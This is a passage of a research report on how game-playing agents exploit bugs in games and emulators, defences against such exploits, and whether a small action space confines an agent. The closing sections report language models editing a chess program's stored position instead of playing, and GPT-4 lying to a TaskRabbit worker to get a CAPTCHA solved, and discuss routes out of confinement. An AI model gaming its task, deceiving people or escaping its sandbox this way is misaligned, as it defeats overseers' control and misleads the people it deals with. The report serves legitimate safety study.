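There is good evidence that stronger searches find bugs that weaker ones miss. Go-Explore found the treasure room bug in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which most earlier agents could not have found because they never finished the first level. Earlier *NetHack* agents missed the hallucination trick because they didn't survive long enough to use it. Dharna and colleagues expect the trend to continue, and write that large models trained on internet data can "supercharge" existing failures like these.

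A stronger search also runs into bugs that do it no good. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, reports two of them in *Montezuma's Revenge*. When the score passes 1 million, the counter starts again from zero, and the Arcade Learning Environment treated this as a loss of a million points. The researchers corrected this, and say that no earlier work had scored nearly enough to trigger it. (They presumably leave out their own 2019 version, whose best run scored over 18 million.)

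The second bug is in the software that runs the game and doesn't occur in the original. It stops an agent on its last life from going on to the next level. One version of Go-Explore had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, since dying carried no penalty, so it often reached the treasure room with no lives left. The researchers then ended each of its games at the first death.

A better search may lead an agent to abandon an exploit as well as find one. When Ecoffet and colleagues gave Go-Explore more knowledge of the game, its highest-scoring runs stopped using the treasure room bug because solving further levels earned more points. In SpeedrunBench, thousands of trials saved a lot of time but produced no reported glitch. The bug in *The Lost Levels* was discovered because a casual player's game happened to crash.

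These findings are compatible if the reward determines which exploits a search can find. A stronger search will find more glitches that yield more reward than ordinary play, especially if the reward comes early. More trials alone won't help much in finding code execution as long as the intermediate steps yield no reward and have no visible effect on the screen.

A researcher could change that by rewarding other events that an emulator can detect, such as a table lookup with an index that is too large, or a jump to an address outside the game's own code. Such a search would work more like the one with 180 tries, at least for the steps that the reward covers. It would still face steps that no simple reward describes. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, the players had to choose a level for the final stage and ruled out three worlds because the byte that selects their mountain background is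 also an instruction that freezes the processor.

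## Ways to make a game environment enforce its intended rules

Most of the repairs described so far fixed a single bug after an agent had found it. Sims corrected his collision code, for example, and OpenAI put walls round the hide-and-seek floor. Researchers can also guard against bugs that nobody has noticed yet. They can make an agent's inputs unreliable, run test agents first, run a finished policy on a second system, or build the software so that some kinds of bug can't occur.

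### Sticky actions

Sticky actions, which repeat the previous input on a quarter of frames, make some bugs harder to exploit but don't remove any.

Machado and colleagues tested the idea on the Brute, a program some of them had written to exploit the Arcade Learning Environment's determinism. The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In a deterministic game, one try is enough to determine a sequence's exact score. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games.

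The table compares it with DQN, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. Each program played 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 games.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
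| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62 percent of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11 percent. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's score dropped substantially, although a second learning method in the test lost nearly a fifth of its score in two games.

Suppose an exploit needs a new input on each of 100 successive frames. It works only if no input sticks, which has a probability of

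$$0.75^{100} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-13}$$

or about 3 in 10 trillion. Few exploits are that strict. An agent that decides every four frames makes only 25 decisions in that time, and all 25 take effect at once about one time in 1,300. If each input only has to take effect at some point during its four frames, the whole sequence works 91 percent of the time, because an input fails on all four frames with a probability of just $0.25^4$, or 0.4 percent.

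A policy that watches the screen can also correct itself. With sticky actions, a glitch that takes ten exact frames works 5.6 percent of the time, so an agent that survives its failures and keeps trying needs about 18 attempts on average. Sticky actions hardly affect exploits that only require holding one direction, such as the treasure room bug in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the repeated input is the one the exploit needs. Randomness in the game itself doesn't rule out exploits either. *NetHack* has many chance events, and an agent still learned to hallucinate the Oracle.

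Random idle steps at the start of a game are a weaker measure because everything after them is deterministic. Machado and colleagues say that in *Q\*bert* a perfectly timed sequence can still exploit a bug. They learned this from the researcher Ziyu Wang, about five months before the Freiburg preprint, and don't say which bug it was.

Researchers don't always use sticky actions. Carmack (2025) calls them important in *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, but says that results on Atari 100k, a benchmark for agents that learn from little play, come from deterministic games.

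### Agents as testers

Developers can also use agents to find exploits before players or other agents do. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues built small test levels at the games company Electronic Arts. They left one wall without a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. A scripted character that followed planned routes never went through the wall, but an agent rewarded for approaching its goals learned to do so. In another level, the places where agents ran out of time revealed all five spots where a player could get stuck. Training took between 50 million and 1 billion frames.

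That agent used the missing mesh because it offered a shortcut. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues, 2022) describes RELINE, a method that directly rewards a symptom of bugs. It trains an agent to play and gives it extra reward wherever the game slows down. A search for code execution could similarly reward the agent when execution jumps outside the game's own code.

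In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the researchers marked four gateways as faulty and rewarded the agent the first time it entered each one. RELINE's agents reached all four in an average of 879 of 1,000 games, compared with 25 for agents trained only to play and 1 for random play. The gateways didn't slow the game down, so this result shows only that the reward changed where agents went. In the racing game *SuperTuxKart*, where the researchers measured how long frames actually took to draw, RELINE found 173 slow points, compared with 33 for an ordinary agent and 90 for random driving. "Slow" meant under 218 frames per second, which is a high threshold, but the tests ran on a powerful computer with the lowest graphics settings.

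#### Testing a commercial game

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a development version of Electronic Arts' ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Their agent controlled an attacker and tried to score against a computer-controlled goalkeeper. The agent could act only every fifth frame, and the software smoothed its stick movements, so that a person could repeat whatever it found.

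Twenty ordinary training runs produced only two ways of scoring. Fuchs and colleagues therefore trained agents one after another and gave no reward for a shot taken within 2 metres of where an earlier agent usually shot, unless it was a different type of shot. A series of ten agents took 14 hours on one PC and produced ten strategies. When the researchers showed their first results to the game's developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. Some agents scored without shooting. The researchers' software at first failed to record these goals because they had assumed that every goal follows a shot.

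A person still has to decide which strategies are exploits and which are good hockey. Fuchs and colleagues also warn that an exploit's absence after a repair doesn't prove that the repair worked. In the *Q\*bert* experiments, for example, one of three training runs found the endless level. If that is the true rate, three new runs on the unrepaired game would all miss the bug with a probability of $(2/3)^3$, or about 30 percent. It would take eight runs to bring this below 5 percent.

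#### Language models as testers

A tester has to recognise a bug as well as reach it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Wuji, a 2019 system that used four detection rules derived from 1,349 real bugs and found three new bugs that developers confirmed. Language models encode some information about how games normally work, so they can report behaviour that looks wrong even if no detection rule covers it.

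*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) reports four previously unknown bugs in two commercial online games. In *GBQA* (2026), Jiang, Chen and Chen tested models on 30 games with 124 verified bugs, and the best model found 48 percent. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), Maniar and Banatt planted 48 bugs in the quests of an unpublished role-playing game at Riot Games. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of them, or 65 percent, and Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted. The 48 and 65 percent figures come from different games, so they don't measure progress between models. In the Riot test, another language model judged the reports with access to the answer key and the game's code. That model was also one of the four testers.

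These agents would probably miss most of the exploits in this report. Maniar and Banatt's agent used commands such as "go to" and "talk to", so it couldn't press a button on an odd frame or close a menu halfway through an action. Their bug categories include unreachable objects and misleading directions, but not corrupted memory. *CA2* (2026) is closer to how speedrunners work because it gives a reinforcement-learning tester the program's call stack, the list of routines currently in progress.

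### A second emulator or a real console

An exploit that depends on an error in one emulator should fail on another emulator or on the original console. Researchers can check this exactly on the Atari because the console is deterministic. They can start two emulators in the same state, send both the same inputs and compare the 128 bytes of memory after every frame. The first difference shows when at least one emulator made an error.

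This test does not catch a bug in the cartridge, because both emulators reproduce it. A player who repeated the *Q\*bert* agent's route on a console learned where the bug was, but this did not prevent it. For physics engines, a real robot can serve as the second system, as it did in the Habitat study.

Keen Technologies, Carmack's company, has built equipment that looks suitable for such tests. A camera films an Atari game while motors move a real joystick. Carmack identifies the console as an Atari 2600+, a modern product that uses an emulator, though Amii's announcement of his talk, *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), calls it "a real Atari console". *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version in which the game runs in the Arcade Learning Environment on a small computer. Neither version checks the emulator against the original hardware.

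The equipment does show how passing inputs through a physical machine affects play. The system takes about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, to respond to a picture on the screen. Javed and colleagues let agents learn six games on one robot for six hours each, then tested the policies on a second, identically built robot, where all six did worse. In *Pong*, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. Further learning on the second robot improved the scores in both games where the researchers tried it.

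These policies learned on a robot, so the experiment doesn't show how policies trained in emulation would perform, which Javed and colleagues leave for future work. Carmack reports that many newer learning methods "fall apart" when an action takes effect late, while most older ones adapt.

The *Pong* result also makes cross-checks harder to interpret. A policy can score lower on a second system even if it never exploited a bug, so a researcher has to check whether the particular trick still works there.

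### Bounds checks and memory-safe languages

Nobody seems to have counted, in an experiment, how many exploits a better-built game environment prevents. But the known exploits show which step each measure would block.

A *bounds check* compares an index with the length of a list before the program uses it. With this check, the search for a free enemy slot in *The Lost Levels* would stop after the sixth slot, which would block the exploit. On an Atari, a simple check takes about four bytes and four clock cycles. A hundred of them would fill a tenth of a 4-kilobyte cartridge and, if each ran once per frame, use about 2 percent of the frame's cycles.

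A bounds check can miss a wrong value that is in range. In *Super Mario World*, a check on the power-up table would reject entry 21. But collecting a mushroom in the non-existent state 5 probably leads to entry 5, which is a valid entry for a different situation, so the game would run the wrong routine without failing the check.

*Memory-safe languages* such as Java and Rust insert bounds checks automatically. They also prevent a program from using an object's memory after releasing it, which would rule out the rock trick in *Ocarina of Time*. But they don't check that the program does what its designer meant. In MineRL, which runs on Minecraft's Java edition, the agent got its phantom items without corrupting any memory. The five-in-a-row programs could have run out of memory in any language.

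In an emulator, memory safety protects the host computer but not the game. A faithful emulator has to let a faulty game corrupt the emulated console's memory, because the real console would. Checks on the emulator's own arrays keep that corruption inside the emulated machine. Stella is written in C++, which leaves many of these checks to the programmer.

### Checking moves and states

A separate program can act as a referee by holding the official state of the game, accepting only legal moves and reporting the results to the players, who have no access to its memory. The games in GBQA have a similar structure, since agents can act only by sending commands to a separate program that contains the rules. Those games still contain the 124 bugs that Jiang and colleagues report, because separating the rules from the agents doesn't make the rules correct.

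Checking moves works well for Go, where the rules forbid many of them, but in most video games every button press is always legal. The Arcade Learning Environment already checks that each action is one of the 18, and all of the *Q\*bert* agent's inputs passed that check. The distant moves in five-in-a-row were also legal, and a referee would have rejected them only if someone had thought to limit the coordinates.

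For video games, a referee would have to check states instead. It could stop the game when Mario's power-up state exceeds 3, or when all the cubes in *Q\*bert* have changed but no new level begins within a few seconds. In a physics engine, it could test each step for free energy:

$$E_{n+1} - E_n \le W + \varepsilon$$

Here $E_n$ is the total energy after step $n$, $W$ is the work that the agent's joints or muscles did during the next step, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for numerical error. This check would probably have caught Sims's twitching swimmers. But each check covers only a rule that somebody has written down, so this one would have missed box surfing, where the agent's own push supplied the energy.

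Javed and colleagues use a check of this kind on their robot. It has the usual 18 Atari actions, but early versions performed them so roughly that the joystick wore out. The researchers made the movements smoother and added a program that constantly measures the current in each motor. If the current exceeds 1.2 amperes, the program briefly stops the motor, whatever action the agent has chosen. After these changes, the same joystick lasted for weeks. Because the check depends only on the current, it works regardless of which sequence of actions caused the strain.

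### Formal verification

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. One common method uses an *invariant*, a set of states $I$ that the program never leaves. The proof has three parts:

1. The starting state is in $I$.
2. If $s$ is in $I$, then $T_{\text{imp}}(s,a)$ is in $I$ for every action $a$ in $\mathcal{A}$.
3. Every state in $I$ has the desired property.

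Therefore no sequence of inputs, however long, can lead to a state without the property, so nobody has to test the $18^{60}$ sequences possible in one second of Atari play.

One example of a property to prove is that *Super Mario World* never reads past entry 19 of its power-up table. If the index is $i = 4k \lor p$, as suggested earlier, with $k$ at most 4 and Mario's state $p$ at most 3, then $i$ is at most $16 + 3 = 19$. The invariant must therefore include $p \le 3$, and the proof must show that no instruction can break this condition.

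The proof fails at the instruction that runs when Yoshi spits something out, because that instruction writes to the stack when the slot number is 255. The programmer then knows that the code must check the slot number, even if nobody has thought of a way to give Yoshi a null sprite.

A proof also depends on a model of the hardware, which typically assumes that every instruction works as documented, that memory keeps its contents and that interruptions come only when the model allows them. Several exploits used details that a simple model would omit, such as the badly timed interruption in NES *Tetris* and the picture chip's changing values in the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* A proof about a console does not cover an emulator that behaves differently.

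Proving that $T_{\text{imp}}$ matches $T_{\text{int}}$ everywhere would require a complete written version of the intended rules, which hardly any video game has. Even with such a proof, the CoastRunners boat could keep circling, because it broke none of the game's rules.

The table shows what each measure can prevent or reveal in each layer. A dash means that it offers little or no protection there.

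| Measure | Game program | Emulator | Training interface | Physics engine | Host computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | Long memorised exploits | Long memorised exploits | – | Long memorised exploits | – |
| Test agents | Some bugs | Some bugs | Some bugs | Some bugs | – |
| Second emulator, console or robot | – | Errors the second system lacks | – | Errors the second system lacks | – |
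| Bounds checks and memory-safe languages | Memory corruption, if the game itself uses them | Memory corruption | Memory corruption | Memory corruption | Attacks through the emulator's memory errors |
| Legal-move referee | Illegal moves | – | Illegal moves | – | – |
| Checks on states | Breaches of written rules | Breaches that show in the game's state | False rewards, if a rule covers them | Free energy and similar errors | – |
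| Formal verification | Breaches of proved properties | Breaches of proved properties | Breaches of proved properties | Breaches of proved properties | Escapes, if the proof covers the emulator |

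## Whether intent or implementation limits a fixed action space

A proof that a game never breaks a rule must cover every state that any sequence of inputs can reach, including states nobody has thought of. A precise way to study what a short list of inputs limits is to compare the states reachable under the intended rules with those reachable under the implemented rules.

### Reachable states

Begin with a set that contains only the game's starting state, $s_0$. Add every state that one input leads to, then every state that a further input leads to, and continue until nothing new turns up:

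$$R_0 = \{s_0\}, \qquad R_{n+1} = R_n \cup \{\,T(s,a) : s \in R_n,\ a \in \mathcal{A}\,\}$$

The final set, $R(T,\mathcal{A})$, contains the *reachable states*. It depends on both the action space $\mathcal{A}$ and the transition function $T$, so the same action space can give a much larger set under $T_{\text{imp}}$ than under $T_{\text{int}}$.

Suppose a character stands on a row of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, and the player can press left or right. The character is meant to stop at both ends, so the game has four intended states. The program stores the square's number in one byte, and the programmer included a check for the right end but forgot the left. If the player presses left on square 0, the byte wraps round to 255. Further presses give 254, 253 and so on, so the player can reach all 256 values with the same two buttons.

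If the controller has no left button, the player can again reach only four states, although the fault is still in the program. Shortening the list of inputs can remove reachable states but never add any. However, the correct and faulty programs have the same two-button list, so the list alone is not enough to determine whether the player can reach 4 states or 256.

The list of actions also affects how many steps it takes to reach a state. Reaching the value 100 takes 156 presses of the left button, but a command that could set any value directly would do it in one step.

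Real games show the same dependence on the implementation. In the original arcade *Pac-Man*, a player who gets far enough reaches a "kill screen", a garbled level that nobody can finish normally. Cook and colleagues point out that programs in the *Pac-Man* AI competitions of the 2010s could never reach it, because a researcher had rewritten the game for the competition.

### Weird machines

Computer security has a theory of states like these. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces it to hackers who noticed that their attacks had begun to look like programs. An attacker chooses inputs that make the target's code perform operations its programmer never planned, then uses those operations as the instructions of a *weird machine*. The term comes from a 2009 talk, according to *What are Weird Machines?*, a Dartmouth College web page.

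One of their examples is *printf*, a standard function for formatting text. One of its formatting codes stores the number of characters printed so far. An attacker who controls the text can therefore choose that number by changing the text's length, and can sometimes get the function to write it to an unexpected address. Speedrunners similarly choose a byte by moving a shell.

Bratus and colleagues regard a working exploit as a constructive proof, because it makes the target perform a computation that people thought impossible. They also show how a correct belief about a system can become false. When email was plain text, a hoax warned people that merely reading a certain message would harm their computers. Experts laughed, because text alone could not take over an email program. A few years later, email programs began to run code contained in messages. The warning then became reasonable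 advice, because the same act of opening a message could now run an attacker's code.

#### Intended machines and weird states

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) states these ideas as definitions. It starts with the *intended finite-state machine*, which consists of the states the designer had in mind and the changes each input should cause. Designers seldom write this machine down completely. To run it, a programmer has to write a program that imitates it on a general-purpose processor.

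Dullien uses "emulator" for every such program, not only for console emulators such as Stella. In his sense, the program on the *Q\*bert* cartridge emulates the game its designer imagined.

He divides the processor's possible states into three groups:

- *Sane states* represent a state of the intended machine.
- *Transitory states* occur partway through an intended change and always lead to the intended result, whatever input arrives in the meantime.
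- *Weird states* are all the others.

In the row of squares, the values 0 to 3 are sane and the values 4 to 255 are weird.

A program in a weird state usually keeps responding to inputs with code written for sane states, and the results can be quite different from the usual ones. In *Super Mario World*, for example, collecting a mushroom in power-up state 21 makes the processor run a list of pictures as code. Each input then acts as an instruction for a machine nobody designed. Dullien notes that the attacker has to discover what these instructions do, that they are often very awkward to use, and that it is hard to determine in advance what such a machine can compute.

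To exploit a program in his sense, an attacker brings it into a suitable sane state, moves it from there into a weird one, and then sends inputs until it violates a *security property*. A security property is a statement that should hold for the intended machine however anyone uses it. For a game-playing agent, it might be that the score rises only when the player scores, or that no input changes a file on the host computer. A program can enter many weird states without violating either property.

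#### One flipped bit in two programs

Dullien tests the theory on a small password server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of 32-bit numbers, each a password and a secret. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns the secret and deletes the pair. The server counts as secure if nobody can obtain another person's secret with better odds than by guessing passwords.

He wrote two programs for this intended machine. The first keeps the pairs in a plain row, and the second keeps them in linked lists, where each record has three cells: a password, a secret and the address of the next record. He then lets an attacker pause the program once and flip any single bit of memory outside the registers.

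The attack on the linked lists goes as follows:

1. The attacker stores and retrieves pairs until one of his own records lies directly before the victim's in memory.
2. He flips one bit in the address that leads to his record, so that the address points one cell too far along.
3. The program now mistakes his secret for a password. He knows this number and sends it, and the program finds a match and releases the record.
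4. On releasing a record, the program writes an address into its third cell. Because everything is one cell out, it overwrites the victim's password instead.
5. The attacker can predict the new value. He sends it as a password and receives the victim's secret.

Flipping a bit gives an attacker almost no advantage against the plain row. Dullien proves that an attacker could achieve the same result without the flipped bit by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. With about 4.3 billion possible passwords, 10,000 extra guesses raise the chance of success by about 2 in a million.

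The two programs accept the same inputs, imitate the same intended machine and face the same attacker. They differ only in how they arrange their data, so neither the list of inputs nor the designer's intent can explain why one program is safe. The result covers only a tiny program, a single flipped bit and one property, and Dullien says such proofs are extremely difficult for complex systems.

Attackers cannot redirect the processor to their own code in either program. Dullien suggests that attackers usually try to do this because it lets them program an ordinary processor with documented instructions instead of an awkward weird machine. That also explains why speedrunners work so hard to reach a loader. An agent that needs only a higher score may not need one, since a weird state that produces points is enough.

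#### Glitches without a weird state

Looking for weird states misses glitches that reach an ordinary state by an unintended route. A hide-and-seek seeker standing on a box beside the hiders' fort is in an ordinary position, but the designers didn't intend the way it got there. Nintendo meant players of *Super Mario World* to reach the end credits, but not from the third level. A full comparison of $T_{\text{int}}$ and $T_{\text{imp}}$ therefore has to include the steps between states as well as the states.

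### The case that only the implementation counts

Dharna and colleagues claim that only the implementation binds an agent, and part of that claim is true almost by definition. An input has whatever effect the machine gives it, so a byte can wrap round even if the designer didn't expect it to. A designer's expectation limits the agent only if somebody turns it into code, hardware or a check on the results.

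An agent's search may never lead it to a state that it could reach. Two of the three training runs on *Q\*bert* missed the blinking level, and earlier *NetHack* agents missed the false Oracle. Dharna and colleagues predict that a system which can achieve its goal by reaching outside the intended sandbox "will do so", but the evidence from games does not support this as a general rule.

#### The evolved radio

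A designer can also overlook a physical influence that is not in the code. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an experiment from 2002 or earlier in which Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second. The search could connect ten transistors by setting electronic switches on a circuit board. Engineers normally use a capacitor to control the timing, but Layzell wanted a circuit without one.

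Oscillation is very unlikely to arise by chance in such a network, so rewarding it alone gave the search nowhere to start. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even when the output was only noise. The score depended on 20 measurements taken over two milliseconds.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. But some circuits with high scores did not oscillate steadily. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial and picked up radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The circuits amplified these signals, which stayed steady just long enough to score well.

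Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to earth. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

The search could only set a fixed group of switches. The researchers knew what each switch did, but they left the air around the circuit out of their list of things that could affect it. The experiment is evidence only that a circuit's surroundings can influence it. Bird and Layzell don't report a circuit that changed anything on the nearby computers, so the radio doesn't show that a system can act on its surroundings through a limited set of switches.

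They also make a point in favour of confinement. In a simulation, the experimenter has to program every way the surroundings can affect a sensor, so a simulated circuit can't discover radio waves that nobody simulated. When the researchers simulated a working oscillator, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, the simulation did not oscillate.

A fixed action space does limit agents in simulators, but the limit comes from what the experimenter programmed rather than what they intended. In five-in-a-row, the organisers presumably never thought of memory as part of the game, yet a legal move exhausted it. A simulation also runs on physical chips. Dullien mentions Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which heavy use of some memory cells flips bits in others, so even a correct program can end up in a weird state.

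### Whether glitches break the rules

Speedrunners and the scholars who study them have argued about intent and implementation for years, mainly to decide what counts as cheating. In *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, Scully-Blaker summarises a distinction he introduced in 2014 between a game's implicit and explicit rules. The *implicit rules* are those that players generally assume exist, because of how other games work or because they are absorbed in the game's world, while the *explicit rules* are the code. He concludes that a speedrun can break implicit rules but never conflicts with explicit ones.

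The explicit rules are roughly $T_{\text{imp}}$. The implicit rules resemble $T_{\text{int}}$, except that they come from players' expectations. The two can differ, for example when a designer intended a secret passage that no player would expect.

Hemmingsen argues in *Code is Law* (2020) that speedrunners treat a game's code as its physics. On this view, a player may walk through a wall if the code allows it, because nobody can cheat by obeying the laws of physics. But speedrunners forbid modifying the console or hacking the game from outside.

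Hemmingsen also argues that the desire to subvert the programmers' intentions matters more to speedrunners than skill or shared knowledge of the game. If he is right, the programmers' intent doesn't limit what speedrunners do but is still part of why they do it. An agent that maximises a score has no such motive, and the *Q\*bert* agent gained nothing from surprising anyone with its route.

Ricksand raises several objections to separating implicit from explicit rules. If the implicit rules are whatever the average player assumes, they change as the players change. If the explicit rules allow everything the code permits, cheat codes should be acceptable even in runs that forbid glitches, yet speedrunners reject them everywhere.

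Programmers put cheat codes in games deliberately, so the codes agree with both $T_{\text{int}}$ and $T_{\text{imp}}$, but speedrunners still don't accept them. Speedrunners must therefore follow further rules that come from neither the designer nor the software.

Cook and colleagues describe how players negotiate these rules for each game. *Super Mario 64* has separate competitions for finishing with 120, 70, 16, 1 or 0 stars, and some games have a category that forbids leaving the level's boundaries. Such a rule works because players know about it and want their runs to count.

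An agent in training usually has no information about such an agreement. Researchers can still enforce one by inspecting the results, as Ecoffet and colleagues did with the treasure room bug in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The rule limits which results the researchers keep, but the agent could still reach the treasure room.

### The case that a small action space still confines

A short list of inputs still has some value as protection. People who expect it to confine an agent can give at least four reasons, each somewhat convincing.

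One advantage of a small interface is that researchers can check it completely. The Arcade Learning Environment has to recognise only 18 numbers, and a tester can try them all in a moment. Bratus and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer simple inputs. An algorithm can check whether two communicating programs interpret every message in the same way if the messages follow a simple enough grammar, as a list of 18 numbers does, but beyond a certain complexity no algorithm can do this in general.

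This protects well against malformed inputs, but only in the program that receives the number. In the row of squares, an interface could correctly pass on all 156 left-button presses while the game went further and further wrong. The effect of a press depends on the game's state, and there are far too many states to test. The StarCraft agents' move commands were also valid, though they gave another program control of the units.

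A second reason is that training seldom rewards an agent for leaving its game. Dullien's attacker understands the target and wants to violate a security property, whereas training a game-playing agent only strengthens whatever behavior earned points. His theory therefore describes what can happen, but gives little indication of how often an ordinary agent will make it happen.

But this protection depends on the reward. Crashing an opponent's computer won matches in five-in-a-row, so evolution selected for it. If a researcher rewards unusual jumps in the code, or asks a language model to look for an exploit, the protection is gone even though the available inputs are the same.

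It may also seem that an agent which sees only the screen can't manipulate memory. It certainly has a harder time finding an exploit, but carrying one out is another matter. In a deterministic game, the starting state and the inputs determine the whole memory after $n$ steps:

$$s_n = T_{\text{imp}}\big(\dots T_{\text{imp}}(T_{\text{imp}}(s_0, a_1), a_2)\dots, a_n\big)$$

Anyone with a copy of the game and an accurate emulator can work out $s_n$ in advance. The device that entered *Snake* and *Pong* into *Super Mario World* needed no view of the screen or the memory. Random events such as sticky actions make $s_n$ uncertain, so a player would have to judge from the screen whether each step had worked.

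The best of the four reasons is that every layer needs its own flaw. Suppose an agent has a probability $p_i$ of finding a usable flaw in layer $i$, and that success in one layer doesn't help in the next. Its chance of getting through $k$ layers is then

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

With three layers and a 1 in 100 chance for each, the combined chance is one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why getting from a joystick to the host computer is much harder than getting a false high score, which often takes only one flaw.

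The formula has two weak points. First, layers aren't always separate, as with the commands built into the Super Game Boy. Bratus and colleagues add that the interaction between layers can cause unexpected behaviour, so testing each one alone isn't sufficient. Second, the small probabilities apply to discovering a flaw for the first time. After somebody publishes it, an agent that has learned about it from text doesn't need to discover it, though it still has to carry out the steps.

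### What a Go program can send

The number of inputs says surprisingly little about how much an agent can do with them. A Go board has 361 points, and a player can also pass, so a Go program has 362 possible outputs. Each one carries at most

$$\log_2 362 \approx 8.5 \text{ bits}$$

and a game of 200 moves carries about $200 \times 8.5 / 8 \approx 212$ bytes. This assumes that the program plays both colours. If it plays only one, it sends about 106 bytes. (Players can't use occupied points, which lowers the 212 bytes to about 200 if nobody captures any stones.)

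Even 106 bytes would be more than enough for the seven-byte loader from *Super Mario World* or the 39-byte program that crossed from the Game Boy to the Super Nintendo, so a Go program could send a small payload in a single game. The payload would normally have no effect, because the program that reads the moves uses each number only to place a stone and apply the rules of capture.

A small mistake in that program could change this. Suppose it stores the board as 361 bytes, numbered 0 to 360, and uses 361 for a pass. If the programmer forgets to treat a pass separately, the program writes a stone into the byte just after the board. The effect depends on whether that byte is unused or holds, say, the number of captured stones.

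A tester would probably notice this, because trying all 362 outputs on an empty board takes almost no time. But a fault that appears only in certain positions could remain, because there are about $10^{172}$ ways to fill the board with black stones, white stones and empty points, too many to test. The program is small enough, however, that a programmer could realistically prove that no move ever writes outside the board. Go moves would then be a very secure form of confinement, whatever message the stones spelled out.

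### Agents with a command line

An agent that types one character at a time into a command line has 96 possible actions (the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard and the enter key), compared with the Go program's 362. Yet the command-line agent can delete files, run programs and contact other computers, because the software that reads the characters is designed to carry out such commands.

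In a 2025 study by Palisade Research, which investigates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, language models had to beat a much stronger chess program. They had a command line on the computer running the game, and some of them changed the stored position of the pieces instead of trying to win by playing.

The models could alter the chess position with a few commands and without putting any software into a weird state, because changing files is one of the command line's intended uses. They broke only the intended rules of the task, which no software enforced. If they could have sent only chess moves, they would have needed a bug in the chess program to get the same result.

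Agents with general tools therefore pose a different problem from agents limited to a joystick. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their agents had got into real organisations' systems during tests.

A person can also read and act on an agent's outputs. Dharna and colleagues retell a safety test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, could only produce text, so a researcher typed and clicked for it. A website required visitors to solve a puzzle to prove they were human. The researcher suggested TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do small jobs, and GPT-4 asked a worker there for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

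The researchers had supplied the account and the idea of hiring someone, but the model came up with the lie itself. The testers were investigating whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, and concluded that it wasn't reliable enough to do so. It still got past the website's check without exploiting a software flaw, because two people acted on the text it produced.
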